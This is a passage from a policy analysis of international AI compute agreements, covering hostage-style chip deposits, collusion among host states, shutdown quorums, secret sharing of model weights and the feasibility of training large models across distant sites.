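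A third possibility is for each country to keep its chips at home but leave them open to attack. Schelling pointed out that a government that chooses not to defend the people in its cities has in effect given the enemy hostages without moving them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect something similar to arise between major powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it, for example by cyberattack, and the rival might hold back to avoid losing the project.

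A data centre that a rival can destroy but not use is a better hostage than chips the rival holds, because destroying it gives the rival no direct gain in computing power. Neither side has to move chips to a hostile country, either. But an attack on another country's territory could start a war. The threat also works only while both sides remain vulnerable, and each would have a strong incentive to hide its sites, strengthen their defences or spread them out, whereas chips in crossed deposits are already within the rival's reach.

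Critics of MAIM doubt that a government could recognise a dangerous project early enough to sabotage it, or that the damage would last if the developers had copies of their model elsewhere. If one side thought it would soon lose the ability to sabotage the other effectively, it might attack a project that posed little immediate danger. Schelling considered the nuclear balance stable only if neither side could use a surprise attack to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. An AI system that was very good at cyber defence might protect its owner from retaliation, so the rival would want to act before the system was ready.

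Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer the objection that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities by saying that they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, much as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence without calling for nuclear war. They argue that states already have the means and the motive to threaten AI projects that could upset the balance of power, so it is better to make the resulting standoff stable. This is a fair answer to that objection but a weaker answer to doubts about timing, since they claim that MAIM can discourage dangerous projects and avoid escalation only "if carefully maintained".

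Combining the two methods would create a new problem. If B had chips in A's data centres, B would destroy its own property by attacking those centres, so A might put B's chips next to its most sensitive projects to deter an attack. An agreement that relied partly on the threat of sabotage would need to keep the deposited chips in separate buildings.

### Russia's frozen reserves

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its central bank had reserves of about $640 billion, much of it in Western currencies and financial institutions. Days later, the United States, the European Union and their allies immobilised roughly $300 billion of this money, which Russia still owned but could no longer use. Most of it was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium.

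The exposed reserves did not deter the invasion, perhaps because Moscow had not expected to lose access to them. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said a month later that nobody could have predicted the freeze. Assets held as hostages can restrain their owner only if the owner believes they are in danger, so two countries that exchanged chips would need to say plainly, in advance, which actions would forfeit the chips.

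The holders' restraint is more encouraging for the idea. Money is as useful to its holder as to its owner, and Ukraine badly needed it, yet by the end of 2025 Western governments had not confiscated the Russian principal. They used the income it earned to back a $50 billion loan to Ukraine. That December, EU leaders chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine rather than lend it the Russian money. Belgium was worried about lawsuits and Russian retaliation, and some other governments feared for Europe's reputation as a safe place to keep reserves.

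Hosts of AI chips might also worry about their reputation. But European governments could borrow instead of taking the Russian money, and they didn't have to take it before someone else did. A host that thought it could win an AI race by seizing the chips a month early would be much more tempted.

Russia retaliated by trapping foreign investors' securities and dividends in restricted accounts, and in 2023 it took control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg. But Western central banks had no comparable reserves in Moscow for it to freeze. Russia could therefore threaten mainly private companies, whose losses Western governments could tolerate more easily than their own.

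### Leased aircraft in Russia

When the war began, Russian airlines were flying roughly 500 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies, worth about $10 billion. EU sanctions gave the owners until 28 March 2022 to end the leases. On 14 March, President Putin signed a law that allowed airlines to register the aircraft in Russia and keep flying them. AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, lost more than 100 planes and recorded a charge of about $2.7 billion.

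Each side could say it was responding to the other. The owners were obeying sanctions imposed because of the invasion, while Moscow presented its law as a defence against the sanctions. A dispute over chips could easily look the same, particularly if one government cut off software updates before the other sent in troops.

Aircraft resemble chips more closely than bank deposits do, because they are machines the holder can use at once. They also depend on their makers, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying Russian airlines with parts and technical support. The airlines kept most of the planes flying by buying parts through other countries and stripping some aircraft to repair others. Withholding parts made the planes more expensive and probably less safe to operate, but did not quickly ground them. If chips decayed as slowly, a host with enough of them could finish a forbidden training run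 long before the shortage of parts became serious.

Russia had no comparable fleet abroad for the lessors' governments to seize in return. Some owners recovered part of their losses, and in 2023 a Russian insurer paid AerCap $645 million for 17 of its aircraft and some spare engines. The compensation also let Russia keep the planes. A similar payment for seized chips would do little to compensate a government that had lost an AI race because of the seizure.

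### The two smallpox collections

After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over. By the mid-1980s, only two had permission to keep it, one at the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and the other in Moscow. The Russian collection moved to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, in 1994. The organisation's member states set a 1999 date for destroying both collections but postponed it, and neither country has destroyed its own.

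These collections are not mutual hostages, because each country keeps its own samples at home. If Russia expelled the inspectors from Vector, the United States would lose no virus, and it could not punish Russia by seizing the samples in Atlanta, which it already owns. Having similar stocks instead reassures each government that the other has no monopoly. The survival of this arrangement is therefore weak evidence of whether countries would respect property that a rival had left in their care.

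Official equality may not have prevented cheating either. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced tons of smallpox virus for use in weapons. If he was right, it did so while Moscow housed one of the two authorised collections. In 2014, workers also found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington. Unlike a virus, AI chips cannot be grown from a tiny sample, but an undeclared stock of either would upset a balance based on declared stocks.

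## How many host states, and how many would have to collude

A country cap protects against a government that acts alone. If two hosts at the cap seized their chips together and could use them as one cluster, they would finish a dangerous training run in half the time that other states need to respond. Negotiators therefore have to choose how many colluding hosts the pool should withstand, which determines how many hosts they must recruit.

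### The counting rule

If n hosts have equal shares of the pool, any k of them together hold k/n of it. Keeping that amount within the country cap requires

n ≥ k × pool / cap

The table applies this rule to a pool of ten million H100-equivalents, about half the world's frontier AI chips, with a response time of 30 days.

| Dangerous run (FLOP) | Hosts for safety against any one | Against any two | Against any three |
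|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10,368 | 20,736 | 31,104 |
| 10^26 | 104 | 208 | 312 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 21 | 42 | 63 |
| 10^27 | 11 | 21 | 32 |

No agreement could satisfy the first row, which uses the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The last two rows are more realistic. With 21 hosts, each would have about 476,000 chips, which would draw roughly half a gigawatt if they were as efficient as OpenAI's. Finding 21 stable countries with that much spare electricity would be hard, and finding 42 or 63 would be much harder.

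The required number of hosts also grows as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a dangerous training run falls by two-thirds each year, a pool that needs 21 hosts today will need 63 after a year and 187 after two. The parties to an agreement could not recruit hosts that fast, so they would have to shrink the pool or find another safeguard.

The coalition threshold, the smallest group of hosts whose joint seizure would be decisive, is different under the relative test. If all the other states pooled their chips in response, the colluders would need more than half of the usable total, whatever the size of the pool. With 21 equal hosts, that means 11. Under the absolute test, two of the 21 would be enough for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Governments that fear domination by a rival can therefore tolerate far fewer hosts than governments that fear any hasty superintelligence.

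### Unequal shares

The counting rule assumes equal shares, but an actual pool would probably have a few large hosts and many small ones. The safe approach is to add up the shares of the k largest hosts. If five hosts have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the two largest together hold a 55% majority, although the average share of 20% would suggest that a majority takes three hosts.

Game theorists call a group a minimal winning coalition if it can win but would fall short if any member left. This example has six. The two largest hosts form one, the largest can combine with any two of the three smallest, and the second and third largest can combine with either of the two smallest. A monitoring body could use such a list to decide which relationships to watch.

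Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed a way to measure each member's power. Members join a coalition one at a time, and the member who turns it from losing to winning is pivotal. A member's power index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that member is pivotal.

Forethought's plan would put half of the project's chips in the United States. It doesn't specify how the other eight founders would divide the rest, but equal shares would give them 6.25% each. Suppose a coalition needs more than half of the chips to be decisive, and countries join it one at a time. The United States then makes the coalition decisive unless it joins first, because the other eight have only 50% between them. It joins first in one-ninth of the possible orders, so its Shapley–Shubik index, the share of orders in which its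 joining is decisive, is 8/9, or 89%. Each of the others has an index of 1/72, or about 1.4%.

The next table shows what happens as the American share falls and the other eight divide the remainder equally.

| US share of chips | US power index | Accomplices the US needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 1 |
| 40% | 56% | 2 |
| 30% | 33% | 3 |
| 20% | 22% | 4 |
| 11% (all equal) | 11% | 4 |

With a 50% share, the United States could pass the threshold with help from New Zealand alone, and probably wouldn't need that help because of the private chips on US territory. Cutting its share to 30% would reduce its index by more than half, and it would then need three accomplices. Further cuts would bring much less benefit. This is useful for bargaining, because Washington might accept 30% even if it would never accept an equal share.

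If instead the United States and China each hosted 30% of the chips and eight other countries hosted 5% each, either large host would need the other, or five of the small hosts, to control a majority. Each large host's Shapley-Shubik index would be 28%, slightly less than its share of the chips, while each small host's would be 5.6%, slightly more than its share. Shapley and Shubik noticed the same pattern among shareholders and thought it suggested a highly unstable situation. In a pool, each large host would have a reason to court the small hosts, or to fear that its rival was already doing so.

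The index treats every order as equally likely, so it counts a joint seizure by the United States and China as just as likely as one by the United States and the United Kingdom. It measures the opportunities for collusion that the shares create, but estimating which states would take them requires some knowledge of politics.

### Why independence matters

Suppose ten hosts each hold 150,000 chips from a pool of 1.5 million, and a dangerous run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Three hosts together stay within the 30-day cap of 480,000 chips, and four exceed it. Assume each host has a 5% chance of seizing its chips at some point during the agreement, whatever the others do.

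If each of ten hosts independently has a 5% chance of seizing the chips it holds, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The chance that four or more do is only about 0.1%, and even those four would have to act at about the same time and work together for the seizure to be decisive. If one country with the same 5% chance hosted the whole pool, any seizure would be decisive. Dispersal would therefore make a decisive seizure about fifty times less likely, although it would make some kind of seizure eight times as likely.

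This benefit depends on the hosts deciding independently. If the ten hosts formed two blocs of five that each acted as one, either bloc could exceed the cap by itself. The chance of a decisive seizure would then be 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%, which is twice the risk of leaving all the chips in one country. Even five pairs of close allies would raise the chance from 0.1% to 2.3%.

Engineers know this problem from backup systems. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, points out that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a single event that disables every backup at once. For a pool, such an event might be a world war or a discovery that made seizure irresistible. If an event that would lead every host to seize its chips had a 1% chance of occurring, the risk of losing the whole pool with ten hosts would be about 1.1%.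 Doubling the number of hosts would nearly eliminate the 0.1 percentage points that come from hosts deciding independently, but the total would still be about 1%.

One seizure could also cause others, because the remaining hosts might expect the agreement to collapse. However, hosts that seized chips out of fear wouldn't necessarily share them with the first host to do so.

### What binds hosts together

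Alliances are the most visible connection between host states. Of the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan, five already share intelligence, and the other four depend heavily on American military protection. German officials worried about an American takeover could reasonably count them as nine independent hosts, while Chinese officials worried about the whole project might count them as one. Because the count depends partly on which government is making it, an agreement between rival blocs would need to limit how many chips each bloc hosts in total, as well as how many each country hosts.

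A powerful state could also coerce a weaker host. It might threaten to withdraw its troops, call in loans or cut off gas supplies unless the host handed over control of its chips. The host could give in even if it did not want the resulting AI model.

Invasion would be quicker. In August 1990, Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days, and the American-led coalition began its air campaign five and a half months later. If two neighbours each hosted 480,000 chips and one captured the other's intact, it could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days. The defenders might destroy their chips first, and an agreement could help them prepare to do so. Without such preparations, it would be safer to count a weak host and a threatening neighbour as one host.

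A cloud company with sites in ten countries that have no political ties to each other might secretly divert part of each site to the same forbidden run, without any host government taking part. It might do this on its own initiative or on its home government's orders. Limiting how many pooled chips any one company can operate would reduce this danger. It would also help if different companies' sites ran different management software, since a flaw in software they all shared could give a hacker control of the whole pool.

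### What might split the colluders

Hosts would have to trust each other to collude, and the crime itself would make that difficult. They could all receive a copy of the finished model, because copying a file takes almost no effort. But the first partner to get the complete file could withhold it from the others, and any partner might use its copy to build something better. A host invited to collude could also report the invitation to the monitoring body, which might reward it with part of the conspirators' allocation.

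A simple model shows how much fear of betrayal could matter. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements enforced by tamper-resistant chips. They give a country a payoff of 1 if the agreement lasts and 0 if it loses an AI race or the race ends in catastrophe. Breaking the agreement first is worth

W × (1 − D) × p

where W is the value of winning, D is the chance of catastrophe and p is the chance that the first country to defect wins. If W is 1.5 and D is 10%, defection pays only if p is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, it pays above 56%.

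Now suppose the country needs an accomplice and sees a chance b that the accomplice will keep the model for itself. This multiplies the payoff by 1 − b. With W at 2, D at 10% and p at 70%, a country acting alone would expect 1.26 and should defect. A country with an accomplice should hold back if b is above about 21%. Sharing the spoils would also lower W. Aarne and Petrie warn that the result is quite sensitive to the value of winning, and nobody knows how a government in a crisis would judge that value.

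Research on military alliances gives some idea of how often governments keep promises to each other under pressure. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that allies fulfilled their commitments about 75% of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found that they did so only 50% of the time. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimated that about two-thirds of alliances were fulfilled and noted that such estimates depend on definitions and coding rules.

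If a conspirator needed three accomplices and each had a 75% chance of keeping its promise, all three would keep it 42% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, all three would keep it about 13% of the time. The comparison with alliances is loose, because an ally usually has to join a war, whereas a colluding host expects a prize.

The same research is at least as discouraging about the states that would have to stop a seizure, because their promise to do so is the kind that the studies measured. Chiba and colleagues found that multilateral alliances have been less reliable since 1945, although a few closely related cases account for much of the decline. According to Nieman and Gibler, allies are more likely to abandon their commitments when the strategic environment is riskier. A plan would be badly inconsistent if it relied on conspirators breaking their promises to one another but assumed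 that the states opposing them would always keep theirs.

Governments with little trust in each other have also managed to collude. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having military aircraft and tanks, so the German army secretly trained pilots, and later tank crews, in the Soviet Union. The arrangement combined German expertise with Soviet territory. A British newspaper exposed part of it in 1926, but the cooperation continued until 1933. A non-host country with skilled engineers but few chips could make a similar deal with a host that has chips but few skilled engineers. Counting only host states as potential colluders would miss such a partner.

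A conspiracy can also form quickly. In October 1956, British, French and Israeli officials met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, to plan an attack on Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal. They agreed on a plan in three days, and Israel attacked five days later. American pressure soon forced the three countries to stop, but a monitoring body that counted on months of warning would have had about a week.

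### How many members should it take to switch the chips off?

A remote off switch could stop colluding hosts even if they had exceeded the cap, provided it still worked after a seizure. Its usefulness would depend on the shutdown quorum, the number of members that must agree to use it. If Q of the n members must agree, any n − Q + 1 members can block a shutdown by refusing.

The plan for a few remote sites uses a 30% quorum as an illustration. With ten members, any three could then switch off the chips, and eight would have to refuse in order to protect a violator. With a two-thirds quorum, seven members would have to agree to switch off the chips, and four could protect a violator by refusing.

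In the example with ten equal hosts, four is also the number that could carry out a decisive seizure. A two-thirds quorum would therefore fail when the switch was most needed, because those four could vote to protect themselves. More generally, if m colluding hosts would be decisive, Q should be no higher than n − m, so that the remaining members can always act. Here that means six or fewer. Suspending a seizing host's vote would help, but only if members could quickly agree on which hosts had seized chips.

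A low quorum is easier to abuse. Three of the ten members could threaten to shut down everyone's chips unless the others made trade concessions. If the three had found a way to disable the switch in their own chips, they could turn off the other seven hosts' chips and have the only working chips in the pool, despite holding just 30% of it. On the relative test, the switch would have cut the coalition threshold from six hosts to three. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger, in which a state that has escaped the controls on its own chips refuses to authorise other states' chips.

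Forethought's two-thirds rule and the 30% rule are more similar than they appear, because the two-thirds rule applies to unlocking the model, not to switching off chips. Six of the nine founders must agree to unlock the model, so any four can block it. Both schemes let a minority refuse, but that minority must be at least 44% under Forethought's rule and 30% under the other.

Forethought's draft treaty is weaker on this point. It classes enforcement as a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes, weighted by investment. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could block enforcement against itself. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto in any such system, because without one the other states could collude to write rules against them. A state might accept majority rule if it didn't know whether it would be in the majority, but the countries with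 the most chips can probably predict whether they would be.

### Permission to stay on

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet, so a switch that waits for an order can fail. It proposes putting thousands of small security circuits throughout each chip. Each circuit stops essential functions unless it has recently received authorisation. To authorise a circuit, the authorising body signs a licence that works only for a random number the circuit has generated.

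This reverses the quorum, because members have to agree to keep the chips on. In a group of ten, an agreement that required eight signatures on every licence would let any three members stop the chips, while one that required a single signature would let them stop only if all ten refused. Failing to answer in time would have the same effect as refusing, so a low shutdown quorum could also cause accidental shutdowns.

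The length of the licence matters as much as the number of signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest updates that last about three months, which a majority could extend if members can't agree on new rules. That might suit an agreement about safety rules, but a host that seized its 480,000 chips just after a renewal could complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run two months before the licence expired. Protection against seizure would require renewals every few days or hours.

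They also consider letting chips fall back to a restricted mode instead of stopping completely. The chips might still run approved models, for example, but not train new ones. Hospitals and companies could then keep using AI during a dispute, which would make blackmail less effective. Members might also accept a lower quorum. But this would be very difficult technically in early versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such technologies, lists hardware-enabled enforcement among the mechanisms that are not yet reliable enough for international governance.

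Sastry and colleagues discuss a narrower version in which chips would begin a training run only after several parties had signed it. They compare this to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The requirement would stop one party from starting a dangerous run alone, but would give every party with a veto enormous power over technical progress. They consider the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

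### Splitting the key to a model

The quorum for unlocking a model has a much firmer technical basis. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir considered eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir showed how to do the same with one short number per person.

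His method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and someone draws the line y = 7 + 2x. One person receives the point (1, 9), another (2, 11) and a third (3, 13). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone has a single point, and a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

The method can require six people instead of two by using a fifth-degree curve, which takes at least six points to determine. Shamir did the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so every possible secret is equally likely to someone with too few pieces, and even unlimited computing power would not help them.

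In Forethought's plan, the secret would be the key to the model's weights. Any six of the nine pieces would unlock the model, so the founders could lose three and still use it. The five English-speaking founders would hold five pieces and need only one more country to join them. The other four could block them if they all refused.

Shamir recommended requiring a simple majority of the pieces, in this case five of nine, when a key must survive accidents as well as theft. The key could then be recovered even if four pieces were lost, but the five English-speaking countries could unlock the model by themselves. Because those countries cooperate so closely, the two-thirds rule is the better choice.

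Members can also hold different numbers of pieces. If the United States received five and the other eight founders one each, a two-thirds rule would require nine of the thirteen pieces to unlock the model. The other founders could not then unlock it without the United States, so they would lose the main advantage they would otherwise have if the US government seized the American data centres. Negotiators should therefore avoid allocating pieces in proportion to investment.

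The founders could regularly replace all the pieces without changing the key, so that a spy who stole three pieces one year and three the next could not combine the two sets. The old pieces could still be combined with each other, so at least four founders would have to destroy theirs for this to work.

Secret sharing stops protecting a model once a data centre decrypts it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes methods for keeping control divided while the model is trained or used. The parties could each hold some of its parameters, or compute jointly without revealing their parts to each other. They could also run the model in encrypted form, so that nobody could read its results without the necessary keys. Joint computation and encrypted computation are still far slower than ordinary computing, so they are impractical for the largest models today.

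## Running large approved training jobs on divided compute

The caps that limit what a host could train after a seizure also limit what it can train with permission. The earlier cap of 480,000 H100-equivalents per country assumes that a dangerous run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and that other states need 30 days to respond. If the pool is meant for large runs that the agreement permits, and one of them is ten times as large as the dangerous run, a host at the cap would need 300 days to complete it. A single site with 100,000 chips would need four years.

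How much it matters whether sites can train together depends on the agreement's purpose. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling so low that a single large site could finish any permitted run within hours. Forethought's AGI project would probably want larger runs than any done so far. Its hosts would have to be able to train one model together for each host's share of the chips to be small enough to be safe.

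Electricity supply gives AI companies their own reason to divide large training runs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. Most of the evidence on dividing a run therefore comes from developers who wanted cheaper or more plentiful computing, not from people designing treaties.

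### Copying the model or cutting it up

In each training step, the chips process one batch of data and adjust every parameter slightly. The list of proposed adjustments is the gradient. Engineers can divide this work between sites in several ways.

With data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The sites then exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies are identical when the next step begins.

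With pipeline parallelism, each site holds only some of the model's layers, which process data in order. One site might hold layers 1 to 20 and the next layers 21 to 40. Each site sends its intermediate results to the next, and chips at the last site compare the model's output with the right answer. Corrections then travel back through the sites in reverse order. To keep every site busy, engineers split each batch of training data into small pieces and feed them through one after another, so the sites work on different pieces at the same time.

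Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips must exchange partial results several times per layer. Suppose a model has 80 layers with four exchanges each, and the sites are 5,000 km apart. A signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, so the 320 exchanges would add eight seconds of waiting to every pass through the model, however much data the cable could carry.

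Large runs usually combine these methods. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system for training over the internet, explains that engineers assign the heaviest communication to the fastest links. Chips within one machine can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and machines in the same data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes. Participants connected by the internet may have only hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less than machines in the same data centre. Tensor parallelism therefore stays inside a machine, and only data and pipeline parallelism are realistic between countries.

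### How much the sites would have to send

When a model with a trillion parameters is trained with data parallelism between sites, and each number in the gradient occupies 2 bytes, one exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. At one exchange every 10 seconds, a site must send 1.6 terabits per second. If the sites instead train separately for 500 steps of 10 seconds between exchanges, each site can spread the same 16 terabits over 5,000 seconds, which takes about 3 gigabits per second (Gbps).

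These figures are minimums, calculated for the case where the exchange continues in the background while the chips work and each site sends data equal to the model's size once. In a common method, the sites pass data to their neighbours in a ring, and each of n sites sends 2(n − 1)/n times that amount. With eight sites, this raises the two figures to 2.8 terabits and 5.6 gigabits per second. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut both figures to a quarter.

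The higher figure requires dedicated fibre, though not an impossible amount. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic can carry 200 terabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. An ordinary 10 Gbps business connection could handle the lower figure.

With pipeline parallelism, the traffic depends on the amount of data in the batch. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on batches of up to 63 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If the intermediate result for each token is 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes, a site must send about 2 terabytes forward in each step and receive as much back. At 10 seconds per step, that again comes to 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. But the sites can't save up the data for 500 steps, because each needs the previous site's results before it can start work, so engineers can only compress the data. Avraham and colleagues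 compressed theirs about a hundredfold, which would reduce the traffic in this example to 16 gigabits per second.

### What developers have achieved across distant sites

Developers with good network connections between sites have lost little speed by dividing a training run. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions.

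Epoch AI also worked out how a much larger run might be divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States, which would together use 10 gigawatts and be joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The run would train a model of 72 trillion parameters with 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. The sites would exchange gradients after each training step, which would take about five seconds. Even if the chips stopped during each exchange, the run would take at most five days longer than at one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

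*GeoPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centres, calls dedicated networks of this kind impractical because they are expensive and often underused. That may be true for a small cluster, but Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing for a large pool, because its chips and buildings would cost hundreds of times as much as the fibre.

However, all 23 sites are in one country, and each link would carry 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable. A pool spread over several continents therefore couldn't simply copy the design. If the pool's sites exchanged gradients only every 500 steps and sent them over the 40 minutes in between, about half a terabit per second would be enough.

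DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", makes such long intervals possible. Google DeepMind researchers published the method in 2023. All the sites start with the same model. Each trains its own copy for many steps, then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The sites average these changes, use the result as one large gradient to update the original model, and start again from the new version.

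The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so this isn't equivalent to ordinary training. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the loss of efficiency is small even with 500 steps between exchanges, but it grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. On that estimate, eight equal hosts training together would achieve about as much as five or six hosts' chips at a single site.

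Newer results from Google are more encouraging. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the model into 24 fragments and sent one at every step, so traffic was steady and no group of chips had to wait for the others. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well as conventionally trained ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind (Douillard, 2026), gives average test scores of 64.1% and 64.4% respectively. The method was sometimes slightly worse in short runs but caught up in longer ones, which may mean that large approved runs would suffer little. But a 9-billion-parameter model is less than a hundredth the size of the one in the bandwidth example.

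The researchers also tested the method over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. The run was about as fast as in one data centre, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues admit that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because a serious conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth. The method also needs more bandwidth than the 500-step example because it sends each fragment once every 24 steps. A trillion-parameter model would need about 67 Gbps, or 17 Gbps with 4-bit numbers.

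Other groups have trained models over the public internet. The company Covenant AI let anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips join its run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to exchange results, because they compressed the data more than 146-fold. An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, trained for 38 minutes at a time and needed more than eight minutes for each exchange. Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, used pipeline parallelism to train a model on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards.

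| | Parameters | Sites or participants | Connection | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NVIDIA's two-site run** | 340 billion | 2 | Data centres 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| **Google's Decoupled DiLoCo** | 12 billion | 8 groups in 4 regions | 2–5 Gbps | About the same speed as one site |
| **Covenant-72B** | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time | 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 Gbps up | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
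| **INTELLECT-1** | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | Chips busy 82% of the time |
| **Pluralis-8B** | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | Internet | 63% of a data centre's output for the same computing power |
| **Epoch AI's design (not built)** | 72 trillion | 23 | 6,000 terabits per second | At least 95% of single-site speed |

The last column mixes different measures. A chip can be busy 94.5% of the time while each operation improves the model less than it would in a data centre. Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on some tests and worse on others after training on about half as much text, but the two used different data. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, which scored 24% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%.

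The internet runs are also tiny compared with the ones a pool might want. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per training token, which is a thousandth of the dangerous run in the example. Its participants also computed slowly. A host with hundreds of thousands of chips would finish its share of the work much sooner, so it would need faster links to keep up. The two-site NVIDIA run and Epoch AI's calculations are better guides for a large pool, although neither involved a national border.

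Epoch AI expects companies to keep choosing a single campus when it can get enough power. Dividing a run among sites adds points of failure, complicates the engineering, and requires several sets of permits. A new training method might also need more communication than is possible between distant sites. A pool spread over several countries would have all these problems, and permits would probably be harder to get.

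### Who ends up with the weights

Data parallelism gives every host a full copy of the model's weights, however few chips it has. In Google's system, a site that has been offline for a long time gets the current weights from another site before it rejoins. This is useful after a power failure, but it also keeps every host's copy of the model up to date.

A host that seized its site partway through a large approved run could defeat the purpose of the caps. Suppose a sanctioned run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP takes 100 days. By the tenth day, the model has received 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training, the amount that governments in this example consider dangerous. A host that seized its site on the eleventh day would not need a breakout run. The unfinished model might be less capable than one designed for a run of that size, but the host could keep improving it. Its country cap would limit only how fast it could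 do so and how many copies it could run.

Secret sharing would protect the stored weights, but not a working copy on the chips. Pipeline parallelism is more promising because each host needs only its own layers. Avraham and colleagues divided their model into seven parts and stress that no participant ever held all of it. But Pluralis ran the services that saved the run's progress, so a pool that adopted this design would also have to divide the saved copies among its members.

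A patient host might still collect the model piece by piece, for example by bribing someone at a different site each month. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose regularly transforming the parts so that those copied at different times don't fit together. They report that this increased training time by 1.6% and memory use by less than 1%. It would be a low-overhead precaution against slow theft, but hosts that copied their parts at the same moment could still combine them.

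Splitting the model also makes the run more fragile, because training can't continue without all the layers. The members could give each part to more than one host, but then fewer hosts would need to collude to assemble the whole model. With n hosts and s equally replicated parts, s hosts can assemble the model, and the run can stop if n/s hosts leave. The table shows this tradeoff for eight hosts.

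| Arrangement | Fewest hosts that can assemble the model | Fewest departures that can stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Every host has the whole model** | 1 | 8 |
| **2 parts, 4 hosts each** | 2 | 4 |
| **4 parts, 2 hosts each** | 4 | 2 |
| **8 parts, 1 host each** | 8 | 1 |

The number of parts times the number of copies of each part is always eight, so the members can't raise one without lowering the other. Four parts might be a sensible compromise, because the run would survive the loss of any one host and no three hosts could assemble the model. A host with most of the layers might still save a lot of work, since it would have to train only the missing ones.

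Splitting a model also slows training, because each site in a pipeline must wait for data and the waits grow with distance. *CrossPipe* (2025) nevertheless finds that pipeline parallelism is often the best way to use several data centres with limited connections. Better scheduling cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with traditional schedules, and with extra memory the divided run was nearly as fast as one in a single data centre.

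Pluralis's 63% may be a pessimistic guide, since its contributors used home computers that kept joining and leaving. Dividing the compute should also slow larger models less. Epoch AI explains that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that sites must exchange but quadruples the arithmetic, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

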